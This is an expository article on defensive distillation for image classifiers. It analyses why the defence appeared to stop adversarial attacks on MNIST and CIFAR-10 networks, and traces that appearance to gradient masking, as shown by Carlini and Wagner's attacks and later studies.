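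Later studies reached different conclusions about how much smoothing helps. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that several forms of it generally improved robustness on three image datasets, including against one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also found a strong effect against most gradient-based attacks, but it showed how to overcome the defence and concluded that smoothing does not make networks stably robust. Both conclusions are consistent with a network resisting a particular set of attacks, so the 86% and the figure below 1% may show only how well one attack could use each network's gradients.

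### The argument from stability

Papernot and colleagues also tried to show with learning theory that soft labels help a network generalise, or perform well on inputs it has not seen. They relied on a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and others about learning rules, procedures that turn a training set into a model. The theorem has two conditions, in which ε(n) is a quantity that shrinks to 0 as the number of training examples n grows.

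- The learning rule must come close to the lowest possible average loss on its training set. If A(S) is the model that rule A produces from training set S, and L_S is the average loss on S, then L_S(A(S)) may exceed the lowest value that any available model achieves by at most ε(n).
- The learning rule must be stable. If two training sets S and S′ differ in a single example, the losses of the resulting models on any example z may differ by at most ε(n): |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ ε(n).

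If a rule meets both conditions, its expected loss on new examples from the same source approaches the lowest that any available model can achieve.

To apply the theorem, Papernot and colleagues considered two teachers whose training sets differ in one example. They argued that, at a suitable temperature, the two teachers produce nearly the same soft labels, so the distilled networks trained on those labels satisfy the stability condition. Since training also minimises the average loss on the training set, they concluded that a distilled network generalises well.

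The weak step in this argument is the assumption that similar labels produce similar networks. Suppose that one teacher gives an image logits of 10, 6 and 2, and another gives it 10, 8 and 2. At T = 100, their probabilities for the second class are nearly the same, at 0.333 and 0.338. But a student that matches its teacher exactly at T = 100 also reproduces the gaps between the logits. After the reset to T = 1, one student gives the second class a probability of 0.018 and the other gives it 0.119. The high temperature hid the difference between the networks without removing it. As T grows without limit, the labels for all images approach the same uniform distribution, so they become stable but no longer distinguish between images.

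Even a sound proof would not show that distillation protects against adversarial examples, because the theorem concerns the average loss on inputs from the same source as the training data. Papernot and colleagues say in the same paper that inputs an attacker constructs need not come from that source. Their undistilled MNIST network classified 99.51% of the test images correctly, so it generalised very well in the theorem's sense, but the attack still succeeded against it in about 96% of attempts.

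Papernot and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap, stating that they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than one trained without distillation. Such a proof is difficult because the loss is non-convex, and they knew of no good theoretical results on whether deep networks can learn reliably. They offered their analysis as an intuition and a first step in linking distillation, learning theory and robustness.

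### Untested attacks and attackers who know the defence

Because the theory was incomplete, the case for the defence depended on experiments with one attack, JSMA. Papernot and colleagues conceded that distilled networks could still be vulnerable to L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method, or genetic algorithms, which search by repeatedly varying and selecting inputs and need no gradients. They expected distillation to help against these too, and cited Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's early results as promising. They left other distance measures for future work, noting that someone disguising malware, for instance, faces different restrictions from someone altering a picture.

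Papernot and colleagues were more confident about attackers who adapt. They thought defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because the existing attacks were already designed to be "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model". It was not clear to them how attackers could use the knowledge that a network was distilled. They also expected distillation to produce strictly better models, because it raises confidence across much of the input space.

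The premise about optimal attacks was wrong for two of the attacks named. The fast gradient sign method does not search for the smallest change, and JSMA never drops a pixel once it is selected, so it can miss a smaller change that works.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, one of the attacks left open. The same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that knowing about the defence did help an attacker. They made JSMA work again on distilled networks with a few small changes, including dividing the logits by the training temperature before computing the gradients. They urged designers of defences to find out why an attack fails and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt it. In their 2017 paper,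 Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could now evade defensive distillation, and that it had worked partly by destroying the gradients that earlier attacks needed.

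## How robust distilled networks proved to be

The formal definition of robustness starts from a single image x, for which the network predicts the class C(x). The distance from x to the nearest image that the network classifies differently is

Δ(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) }

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change δ under a chosen metric, such as L0, L2 or L∞. Papernot and colleagues define robustness as the average of Δ(x) over images of the kind that the network has to classify. They picture Δ(x) as the radius of a disc around each image, inside which the predicted class stays the same. A classifier that gave every image the same class would be infinitely robust by this definition, so the number means little unless accuracy is also high.

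Researchers can calculate Δ(x) exactly only for very small networks, so for larger ones they use attacks to bound it. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 5, Δ(x) is at most 5. A failed attack gives no bound, because a more thorough search might have succeeded. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, and warn that the bound may be useless if the attack is weak and often fails.

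A success rate is a different measure, the share of attempts in which one particular attack reaches its goal, usually within some limit on the size of the change. If an attack that may alter up to 112 pixels succeeds on 90% of images against one network, at least 90% of the images have an adversarial example within 112 pixels. If the same attack succeeds on only 1% of images against a second network, at least 1% have one, and the other 99% may or may not. The second network could be far more robust than the first, or just as fragile but harder for this attack to search.

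### Attack success in the 2015 experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on two nine-layer convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters to detect local patterns. One classified MNIST digits, and the other, with twice as many filters per layer, classified CIFAR-10 colour images. They attacked each network with JSMA, which sets a few input values to an extreme. They took 100 random test images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. They let JSMA alter at most 112 input values per image because they expected people or anomaly detectors to notice larger changes. This limit is 14.3% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, but only 3.6% of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

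The success rate fell sharply as the distillation temperature rose:

| Training | JSMA success on MNIST | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, JSMA reached 4 of 900 targets on MNIST and 46 of 900 on CIFAR-10. (The paper's text gives CIFAR-10 success rates of 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at T = 20, which differ slightly from those in its table.) Distillation at T = 1 gave little protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, so nearly all the protection came with higher temperatures.

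The MNIST curve levels off at about T = 20 and the CIFAR-10 curve at about T = 40. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the probabilities are by then already so nearly equal that raising the temperature further hardly softens them. The small differences beyond that point are probably noise. On MNIST the success rate was 0.45% at T = 40, 1.45% at T = 50 and 0.45% again at T = 100, a difference of nine attempts.

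Distillation had little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% at T = 20, though this nearly doubled the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images, from 49 to 95. The loss stayed below 1.28% at every temperature. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly at T = 20, from 80.95% to 81.39%, and the largest loss at any temperature was 1.37%. Most developers would accept such losses if attackers could no longer fool the network.

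The table is good evidence that this version of JSMA, limited to 112 changes, rarely works on a network distilled at high temperature. It does not show how far the network's adversarial examples are from the original images.

### The reported gain in robustness

To estimate robustness, Papernot and colleagues also ran JSMA on each of the 10,000 test images towards each of the nine wrong classes. They took the smallest number of input values altered for each image and averaged these numbers. For MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the input values without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, an increase of 790%. For CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, an increase of 556%.

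This robustness estimate averages the smallest successful change to each image, as found by JSMA, an attack that distillation had already made largely ineffective. At T = 20 on MNIST, JSMA succeeded in only 12 of 900 attempts, so it found no adversarial example for at least 88 of the 100 images. Those images have no smallest successful change to average, and Papernot and colleagues do not state what value they used instead.

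The robustness calculation may have counted every failed attack as 112 altered pixels, the most that JSMA was allowed. If at least 88% of images were counted this way, the average would have to lie between 12.6% and 14.3% of the pixels, however close the true adversarial examples were to the original images. The reported average of 13.79%, or about 108 pixels, is within this range. If failures were counted this way, the 790% gain mostly reflects the limit, and a limit of 224 pixels could have roughly doubled the robustness figure without any change to the network.

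Even with a different way of counting failures, JSMA could only give an upper bound on each distance. That bound rises when the adversarial examples move further away, but also when the attack gets worse at finding them.

### The fast gradient sign method and a modified JSMA

In their July 2016 follow-up, Papernot and McDaniel repeated the MNIST experiment with the fast gradient sign method. They set the step size ε to 0.3 and attacked all 10,000 test images. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of them against the undistilled network, and on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at T = 100.

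This extended the result to a second attack and to a different metric, L∞. Papernot and McDaniel still reported a success rate at one fixed step size and did not measure any distances, and they tested only MNIST.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner published results for their modified JSMA. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, it produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The original JSMA had succeeded on 0.45% at the same temperature. Carlini and Wagner trained their own network, but they used the same architecture and nearly the same settings, and its 99.1% accuracy was close to that of the original network.

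Against an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner concluded only that distillation had made the network no more secure. Taken at face value, the numbers would make the distilled network less robust, but the two researchers pointed out that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. This apparent reversal is a good reason not to rank networks by how often a single attack succeeds against them.

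### How the Carlini and Wagner attack works

Comparing distances requires an attack that works about equally well on both kinds of network. Carlini and Wagner set out to build one in their longer paper of August 2016. Like the L-BFGS attack, theirs searches for the smallest change δ that makes the network predict a target class t.

Their first step was to replace the requirement "the network predicts t" with a function that an optimiser can gradually reduce. They compared seven candidates and chose one based on the logits:

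f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), 0 )

The inner maximum is the highest logit of any class other than the target, t. The function is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and reaches 0 when t's logit equals the highest of the others. If an image has logits of 10, 6 and 2 and the attacker wants the second class, f is 10 − 6 = 4. A change that brings the logits to 8, 8 and 2 reduces f to 0. The full version of the function adds a parameter, κ, that lets the attacker require t's logit to exceed the others by some margin. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured distances.

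The attack then minimises a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance and this function:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

While another class scores higher than t, the second term pushes the image towards class t. Once t scores as high as any other class, f stays at 0 and the remaining distance term pulls the image back towards the original. The search therefore tends to settle at the decision boundary, close to the original image.

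The choice of objective function f mattered even on ordinary networks. On MNIST with random target classes, three of the candidates that used probabilities instead of logits found an adversarial example in only 44% to 55% of attempts, while the logit version always succeeded. Probabilities hardly change near the original image and then change abruptly, so no single value of the constant c suits the whole search. The training loss used in the L-BFGS attack also always succeeded, but it produced larger changes to the image.

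The attack must then find a good value of c. If c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image and the class stays the same. If c is too large, the optimiser reduces f as quickly as it can and does little to limit the distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but above 1 the changes were larger than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest c that worked, which Carlini and Wagner found by a modified binary search. When they compared the candidate functions, they tried 20 values of c for each attempt and ran up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a fast form of gradient descent, for each value.

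This search also makes the attack insensitive to the scale of the logits. If a second network's logits were exactly 100 times the first's, f would be 100 times larger everywhere, and dividing c by 100 would restore the original sum. Distillation at T = 100 enlarges the logits by roughly this factor, so an attack that tunes c can compensate for it.

Finally, the attack must keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner did this with a change of variables. The optimiser does not adjust δ directly, but a new number w_i for each pixel, and the altered pixel is

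x_i + δ_i = ½ · (tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w_i gives a valid pixel. Setting w_i = 0 gives a mid-grey of 0.5, and large positive values give pixels close to 1. Cutting off out-of-range pixel values after each step is simpler, but it can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

Two refinements make the results more reliable. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack runs from several random starting points near the original image. Real images store each pixel as one of 256 levels, so the attack also rounds its result to those levels. If rounding undoes the misclassification, the attack searches neighbouring levels to restore it. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the image was still misclassified after this step.

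Their L0 and L∞ attacks use the same ideas. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification, freezes it at its original value and repeats until the L2 attack fails. JSMA instead starts with no altered pixels and adds more. The L∞ attack penalises every pixel change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fit beneath it. Penalising only the largest change would not work well, because reducing that change lets another become the largest.

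On ordinary networks, these attacks gave tighter bounds than earlier ones, at least for L0 and L2. With random target classes on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of JSMA. The new attacks were slower, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

### Distances on ordinary and distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner copied the architectures of the original defence paper and distilled both networks at T = 100, the temperature at which JSMA had done worst. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. All three attacks succeeded every time, on the distilled networks as well as the ordinary ones. The average distances for random target classes were:

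| Metric | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

These averages also show how much the earlier attacks had missed. Distances cannot be negative, so if the average is 19 pixels, at most 17% of attempts can have needed changes to 112 or more pixels (19/112 = 0.17). An adversarial example therefore existed within the limit on altered pixels for at least 83% of attempts, while JSMA had succeeded in 0.45% under the same limit. JSMA can also only set pixels to full brightness, but the definition of robustness does not include that restriction.

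The same reasoning applies to the fast gradient sign method. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the easiest wrong class for each MNIST image, their adversarial examples for the distilled network had an average L∞ distance of 0.14 from the originals. With that average, at most 47% of images needed a change of 0.3 or more, so about half or more had an adversarial example within 0.3. The fast gradient sign method had fooled fewer than 1.5% of images at that step size. These comparisons involve separately trained networks, but differences between training runs could hardly explain gaps this large.

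The easiest-class averages are also the closest match to the definition of robustness, which asks for the smallest change to any other class. In L0, the metric of the original claim, they rose from 8.5 to 10 pixels on MNIST, or 18%, and from 5.9 to 7.4 on CIFAR-10, or 25%. Papernot and colleagues had reported gains of 790% and 556%. (The corresponding L∞ average for the distilled CIFAR-10 network is given as 0.002, lower than the ordinary network's 0.0092. It is so far out of line with the other results that it may be a misprint.)

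Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "provides only marginal value". They described the results as slightly worse for the attacker under L0 and L2 and approximately equal under L∞. This is a fair description of the MNIST results, where distances for random targets rose by 13% to 25%. It fits CIFAR-10 less well, since the average L2 distance rose by 82% and the average L∞ distance by 77%.

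For someone relying on the defence to keep attackers out, "marginal" seems the right word for this gain, because both distances are tiny in absolute terms. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each by about 0.011, or fewer than 3 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The ordinary network's 0.33 corresponds to about 1.5 steps. An attacker could easily make either change without anyone noticing.

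The relative gain is a better indication of whether distillation changes the network's decision boundaries at all, because distances on CIFAR-10 are small for ordinary networks too, and any defence would start from the same low base. An increase of 82% would be respectable for a method that claimed only to move the boundary somewhat further away, but Papernot and colleagues had claimed much more.

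The larger gain on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the argument that soft labels reduce overfitting, since there was more overfitting to reduce on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of new ones, while their MNIST network classified 99.5% of new images correctly. Carlini and Wagner did not propose this explanation, and two datasets are too few to test it.

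### How far other experiments agree

Distances also vary between experiments for reasons unrelated to distillation. *EAD* (2017), which introduced a related attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, applied the Carlini and Wagner attack to ordinary networks of the same design. The average L2 distance for random targets was 1.97 on MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, which is 12% and 19% higher than the 1.76 and 0.33 in the original paper. The difference may be due to a shorter search, which tried nine values of c with 1,000 steps for each. Distillation increased the distance by 25% on MNIST, only about twice the discrepancy between the two papers, and by 82% on CIFAR-10, where the increase is much larger than the discrepancy. Carlini and Wagner reported no repeated training runs, which would have shown how much the distance varies from one network to the next.

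*EAD* also confirmed the main result. Both its own attack and the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of attempts against distilled networks on both datasets, at a range of temperatures.

The same study offers a rough comparison with adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. After the researchers added 9,000 of these examples to the MNIST training set, the average L2 distance under the Carlini and Wagner attack rose from 1.97 to 2.47, the same 25% gain that distillation had produced. But this was a light form of adversarial training, and the attack still succeeded every time.

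All the distances so far come from attacks that follow gradients, so one might suspect that the remaining gain on CIFAR-10 was another case of gradients leading an attack astray. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) provides a check. Its Boundary Attack uses no gradients or probabilities, only the class that the network predicts. On MNIST, the size of the changes it needed rose from 0.0036 for an ordinary network to 0.0042 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.0000056 to 0.000013. (These numbers are on a different scale from the distances in the table above and cannot be compared with them directly.)

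The study called the perturbation sizes "fairly similar" for the two kinds of network and concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. As in Carlini and Wagner's results, the sizes were slightly larger for distilled networks on MNIST and larger by a much greater proportion on CIFAR-10. Because the Boundary Attack does not depend on gradients, this agreement makes it more likely that distillation did move the CIFAR-10 decision boundaries a little further from the images.

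*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, still cites Carlini's work for the view that defensive distillation alone is not enough to guarantee a robust model, and recommends combining it with other defences such as adversarial training.

### Distance and temperature

If high temperature makes a distilled network robust, the distance to adversarial examples should grow as the temperature rises. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST by training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacking each one. With JSMA, the attack's success rate fell rapidly as temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With Carlini and Wagner's own L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05, which is practically zero.

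This is stronger evidence than the comparison at T = 100 alone because, across the same range of networks, the success rate of one attack collapsed while the distance showed no upward trend. Carlini and Wagner concluded that a higher temperature does not increase robustness and "only causes existing attacks to fail more often".

If the distance is no greater at T = 100 than at T = 1, the temperature cannot explain the 25% gain on MNIST. The gain might come from the second round of training or from ordinary variation between trained networks. A correlation near zero rules out a steady increase with temperature, but it is weaker evidence against a small rise limited to the lowest temperatures.

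Carlini and Wagner reported this experiment only for MNIST, where the gain in distance was small, so the 82% gain on CIFAR-10 may still depend on temperature. Training several CIFAR-10 networks at each temperature and repeating the L2 attack would show whether it does, and would take fairly little compute.

*Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) reported, contrary to the MNIST result, that the average smallest change generally increased with the distillation temperature on two datasets, whichever attack was used. Adding an intermediate network between teacher and student increased the distance further in most cases. As with the original 790% figure, the measured distance is the smallest change that an attack found, so it can grow with temperature because the attack gets weaker. To overturn the MNIST result, the study would have to show the same increase under an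 attack whose performance does not depend on the size of the logits.

### How close the attacks come to the true distance

The Carlini and Wagner attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example, so distilled networks could have closer ones that it missed. Researchers can check how tight the bound is for very small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested the attack on ten MNIST images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every image. It then used Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about a network, to search for the closest adversarial example. The attack's results were on average within 11.6% of the proven minimum in L∞ and within 6.2% in L1, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. In some cases they were off by 30% to 40%.

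This suggests that the attack's averages are usually good estimates, but the study did not include a distilled network. If the attack were slightly less accurate on distilled networks than on ordinary ones, that could explain part of the 25% gain on MNIST. It would less plausibly explain the gain on CIFAR-10.

The alternative is to prove a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) does this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For all images within distance ε of the original, the method encloses the output of each unit between two linear functions, layer by layer. At the last layer this gives a lowest possible logit L_c(ε) for the predicted class c and a highest possible logit U_j(ε) for another class j. If

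L_c(ε) − U_j(ε) > 0

then no change of size ε or less can make the network prefer class j to class c. A binary search finds the largest ε for which the inequality holds, and the smallest such ε over all the other classes is the proven lower bound for the image.

The enclosures loosen with each layer, so the bound is usually well below the true distance. For one ordinary MNIST network, the proven lower bounds on L2 distance averaged between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the method, while an attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 1.88. The true average could lie anywhere between the two. The same study reported larger lower bounds for defended networks, including those distilled at T = 100, than for ordinary ones. Adversarial training increased the bounds most.

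Larger lower bounds are evidence for distillation, since a failing attack cannot produce them. They do not prove that the true distance increased, because the bound may be tighter for one network than for another. Proof would require a lower bound for the distilled network that exceeds the upper bound for the ordinary one. With upper bounds two or three times as large as lower ones, this method could not establish a gain of 25%, or even 82%.

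## Why the early attacks failed

Defensive distillation stopped the early attacks even though adversarial examples remained almost as close to the inputs as before. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the inputs. In a distilled network, large logits cause the masking.

### How large the logits become

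Training at temperature T increases the logits of both teacher and student, which offsets the division by T. Once the developer sets the temperature back to 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided.

Carlini and Wagner measured the growth using the L1 norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values. On an undistilled network it averaged 5.8, with a standard deviation of 6.4. On a network distilled at T = 100 it averaged 482, with a standard deviation of 457, which is 83 times as large. (A sum of 5.8 over ten logits would limit the top probability to about 0.97, which is low for a network of this kind on MNIST, so the figures may be averages per logit. The ratio would be the same.)

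Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained a small network to distinguish two MNIST digits. Distillation at T = 30 made its logits roughly 15 times larger. In both experiments, the logits grew very large, though less than in proportion to the temperature.

Katzir and Elovici also tested whether the second network was necessary. They trained a single network at a high temperature, then set the temperature to 1 and used that network without training a student. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found it about as accurate and as resistant to attacks as a distilled network. This suggests that the protection comes from the temperature and that the soft labels add little or nothing.

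### Saturation at temperature 1

If an ordinary two-class network gives an image logits that are 4 apart, the losing class has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or 0.018. If distillation at T = 100 makes the logits 100 times larger, the gap becomes 400 and the losing probability falls to about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero.

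This rounding to zero begins when the logits are about 104 apart. At T = 100, an image can reach that gap if its logits in the ordinary network would have been just over 1 apart.

The decision boundary stays in the same place. Suppose that moving the image in the most effective direction narrows the ordinary network's gap by 2 per unit of distance. It then narrows the distilled network's gap by 200 per unit, and both gaps close at a distance of 2. The straight line is a fair approximation, since Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The losing class's probability, however, rises very differently in the two networks:

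| Distance moved | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 1.9 | 0.45 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1.99 | 0.495 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the distilled network, nearly all of the rise in the losing probability happens in the last hundredth of the distance. At the original image, this probability rises by 0.035 per unit of distance in the ordinary network and by 4 × 10⁻¹⁷² in the distilled one. The distilled network's logits are 100 times more sensitive to the pixels, but its softmax is saturated, meaning that its output is so close to certainty that changes in the logits have no visible effect on it.

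Ordinary networks saturate too, though much less. For one objective that Carlini and Wagner tried on undistilled networks, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the closest adversarial example (2⁻¹) than near the original image (2⁻²⁰).

### The original gradient measurements

Papernot and colleagues had offered small gradients as evidence that distillation smooths a network. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they computed the average size of the gradients an attacker would use. This average was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 images at T = 100. The number of images with an average above 0.001 fell from 4,763 to 172. They reported that distillation reduced the gradients by factors of more than 10³⁰.

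These computations used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so an average below 10⁻⁴⁰ means the gradients were zero or close to the smallest numbers the computer could store. Saturation predicts this result for any image with a gap of more than about 90. It also predicts the 172 exceptions, because the softmax is not saturated for images near a boundary, and the enlarged logits make the slope there steeper than in an ordinary network.

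The flat region around each image can be narrow. Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples on a distilled CIFAR-10 network at an average L2 distance of only 0.60 from the original images.

### Whether the probabilities really became even

Papernot and colleagues attributed the levelling-off of the protection at high temperatures to the output probabilities already being almost even. On CIFAR-10, the highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. Their explanation assumes that the logits stay about the same size as T rises, whereas Carlini and Wagner's assumes that they grow with T. If the logits grew in proportion to T, the highest probability at the training temperature would stay near 0.72 at every T.

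The reported figures are close to what fixed logits would give. If the nine losing classes are equally likely, a top probability of 0.72 corresponds to a gap of 3.1 between the winning logit and the others. Dividing this gap by 20 lowers the top probability to 0.12, and dividing it by 40 lowers it to 0.11.

Papernot and colleagues do not specify whether they trained a separate network at each temperature or recomputed one network's probabilities with different divisors. If they used one network, its logits were fixed, so the reported probabilities do not measure logit growth and are compatible with it. If they used separate networks, the logits hardly grew, which is hard to reconcile with the gradients in the same paper. Those gradients, which are below 10⁻⁴⁰, require a logit gap of about 90, and that gap would give a top probability of at least 0.21 at T = 100. This is nearly twice the 0.11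 reported for T = 40, although a higher temperature should make the probabilities more even. It therefore seems more likely that they used one network.

After distillation at T = 20, the network's confidence at T = 1 averaged above 99% for correct predictions. Either a logit gap of 8 or one of 60 would produce confidence that high, so the confidence does not show how large the gap was.

### L-BFGS and DeepFool

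L-BFGS looks for a small change that lowers the cross-entropy loss on the target class, −log F_t, where F_t is the target's probability. Carlini and Wagner found that on distilled networks the gradient rounded to zero, so the search stopped without making progress. They gave two repairs. The attacker can replace the loss with an objective based on the logits, or divide the logits by the training temperature before the softmax:

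F′(x) = softmax(Z(x) / T)

Dividing the logits by the training temperature T undoes their growth and restores the softmax the network had during training. The division does not change the predicted class, so an adversarial example found this way also works on the network at T = 1.

In exact arithmetic, the gradient of this loss would not vanish. The derivative of −log F_t with respect to the target's logit is F_t − 1, which is close to −1 when F_t is close to 0. A program that computes the softmax first and then takes its logarithm has to get this value by dividing a tiny derivative by an equally tiny probability, which fails once both have been rounded to zero. A program that computes log F_t directly from the logits, as z_t − log Σ exp(z_j), avoids the problem. The failure of L-BFGS may therefore have depended on how the software calculated the loss.

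DeepFool is an untargeted attack that minimises L2 distance. It treats the network as linear near the image, moves the image to where the nearest boundary would then be, and repeats. For a linear function, the distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the slope. In the two-class example, the distilled network's logits would give the correct distance, 400 / 200 = 2. Its probabilities have a gap of 1 and a slope that the computer stores as zero, so the division has no usable result. Carlini and Wagner attribute DeepFool's failure to these zero gradients.

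### JSMA on the probabilities

JSMA originally used the derivatives of the logits. When Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, they used the derivatives of the probabilities instead, as they confirmed to Carlini and Wagner in private correspondence. They therefore tested the defence with the version of the attack that saturation affects most.

The derivative of the target's probability contains F_t as a factor, so it becomes zero when F_t does, and JSMA then has no basis for choosing a pixel. Katzir and Elovici give a slightly different account, in which JSMA needs one pixel that lowers the correct class's probability and another that raises the target's, and saturation removes the gradient needed to find the first. But the derivative of the target's probability vanishes as well. A targeted attack avoids this problem if it uses the logarithm of the probability, whose derivative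 stays large.

The rounding limit may also explain why the protection increased with temperature and then levelled off. If the logits grow in proportion to T, a gap between logits in the distilled network exceeds 104 when the corresponding gap in an ordinary network exceeds 104 / T, which is 21 at T = 5, 10 at T = 10, 5 at T = 20 and 1 at T = 100. Most confident predictions would already have passed this threshold by T = 20, where JSMA's success rate on MNIST levelled off, so a higher temperature could make little further difference. This estimate is rough because the measured growth was less than proportional, but it accounts for the plateau without assuming that the probabilities become even.

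### JSMA on the logits

Taking derivatives at the logits avoids the saturated softmax, but Carlini and Wagner found that this version of JSMA also failed on distilled networks. For each pair of pixels, the attack computes α, the effect of brightening both on the target's logit, and β, the combined effect on all the other logits. It considers only pairs with positive α and negative β, and picks the one with the largest −α · β.

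This rule gives every class the same weight, so JSMA treats equal changes in any two logits as equally important. But if the winning class's logit is 10, raising another class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability practically zero, while lowering the winning logit to 0 can change the probabilities completely. JSMA would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the second change has no effect on the prediction.

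In a short note from July 2016, Carlini and Wagner argued that distillation magnifies this flaw because it makes the logits T times larger, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both α and β by 100 for every pair of pixels, which leaves their signs and the ranking of the pairs unchanged. The attack would therefore alter the same pixels in the same order and succeed on the same images. For JSMA on the logits to work on ordinary networks and fail on distilled ones, the logits must also differ in some other way. For example, the logits of unlikely classes might vary more from pixel to pixel relative to the others, though Carlini and Wagner did not measure this.

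They repaired the attack with three changes:

1. They took derivatives of the softmax output, which automatically gives little weight to classes with very low probabilities.
2. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, so that these derivatives would not vanish.
3. They scored single pixels by α − β, which is much faster than scoring pairs by the product.

With F̂ = softmax(Z(x) / T), the attack picks the pixel p with the largest value of

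2 · ∂F̂_t/∂x_p − Σ_j ∂F̂_j/∂x_p

The probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0 and the second term vanishes. The rule therefore chooses the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. This attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images at T = 100, and it also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100. The attacker needs only a suitable number to divide by, and no new information about the decision boundary.

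### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it works equally well with large and tiny gradients. But the sign of zero is zero, so if every entry is zero, the attack returns the original image.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) observed vanishing gradients in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They distilled networks at T = 50 on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). On MNIST and notMNIST, attacking the distilled networks usually left the original images unchanged, so the resulting images didn't fool undefended networks either. When they tried a targeted version of the attack, which lowers the loss on a chosen wrong class, the gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the undefended ones.

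Katzir and Elovici found the same contrast on their two-class network at T = 30. The untargeted fast gradient sign method and a version that takes many small steps both failed, while the targeted versions of both succeeded. They explained the difference with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. At T = 1, the gradient for logit i is F_i − y_i, where y_i is 1 for the class whose loss the attacker computes and 0 for the others. An untargeted attack uses the correct class, so every entry of the gradient is zero when F is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. A targeted attack uses a wrong class, whose entry is then 0 − 1 = −1.

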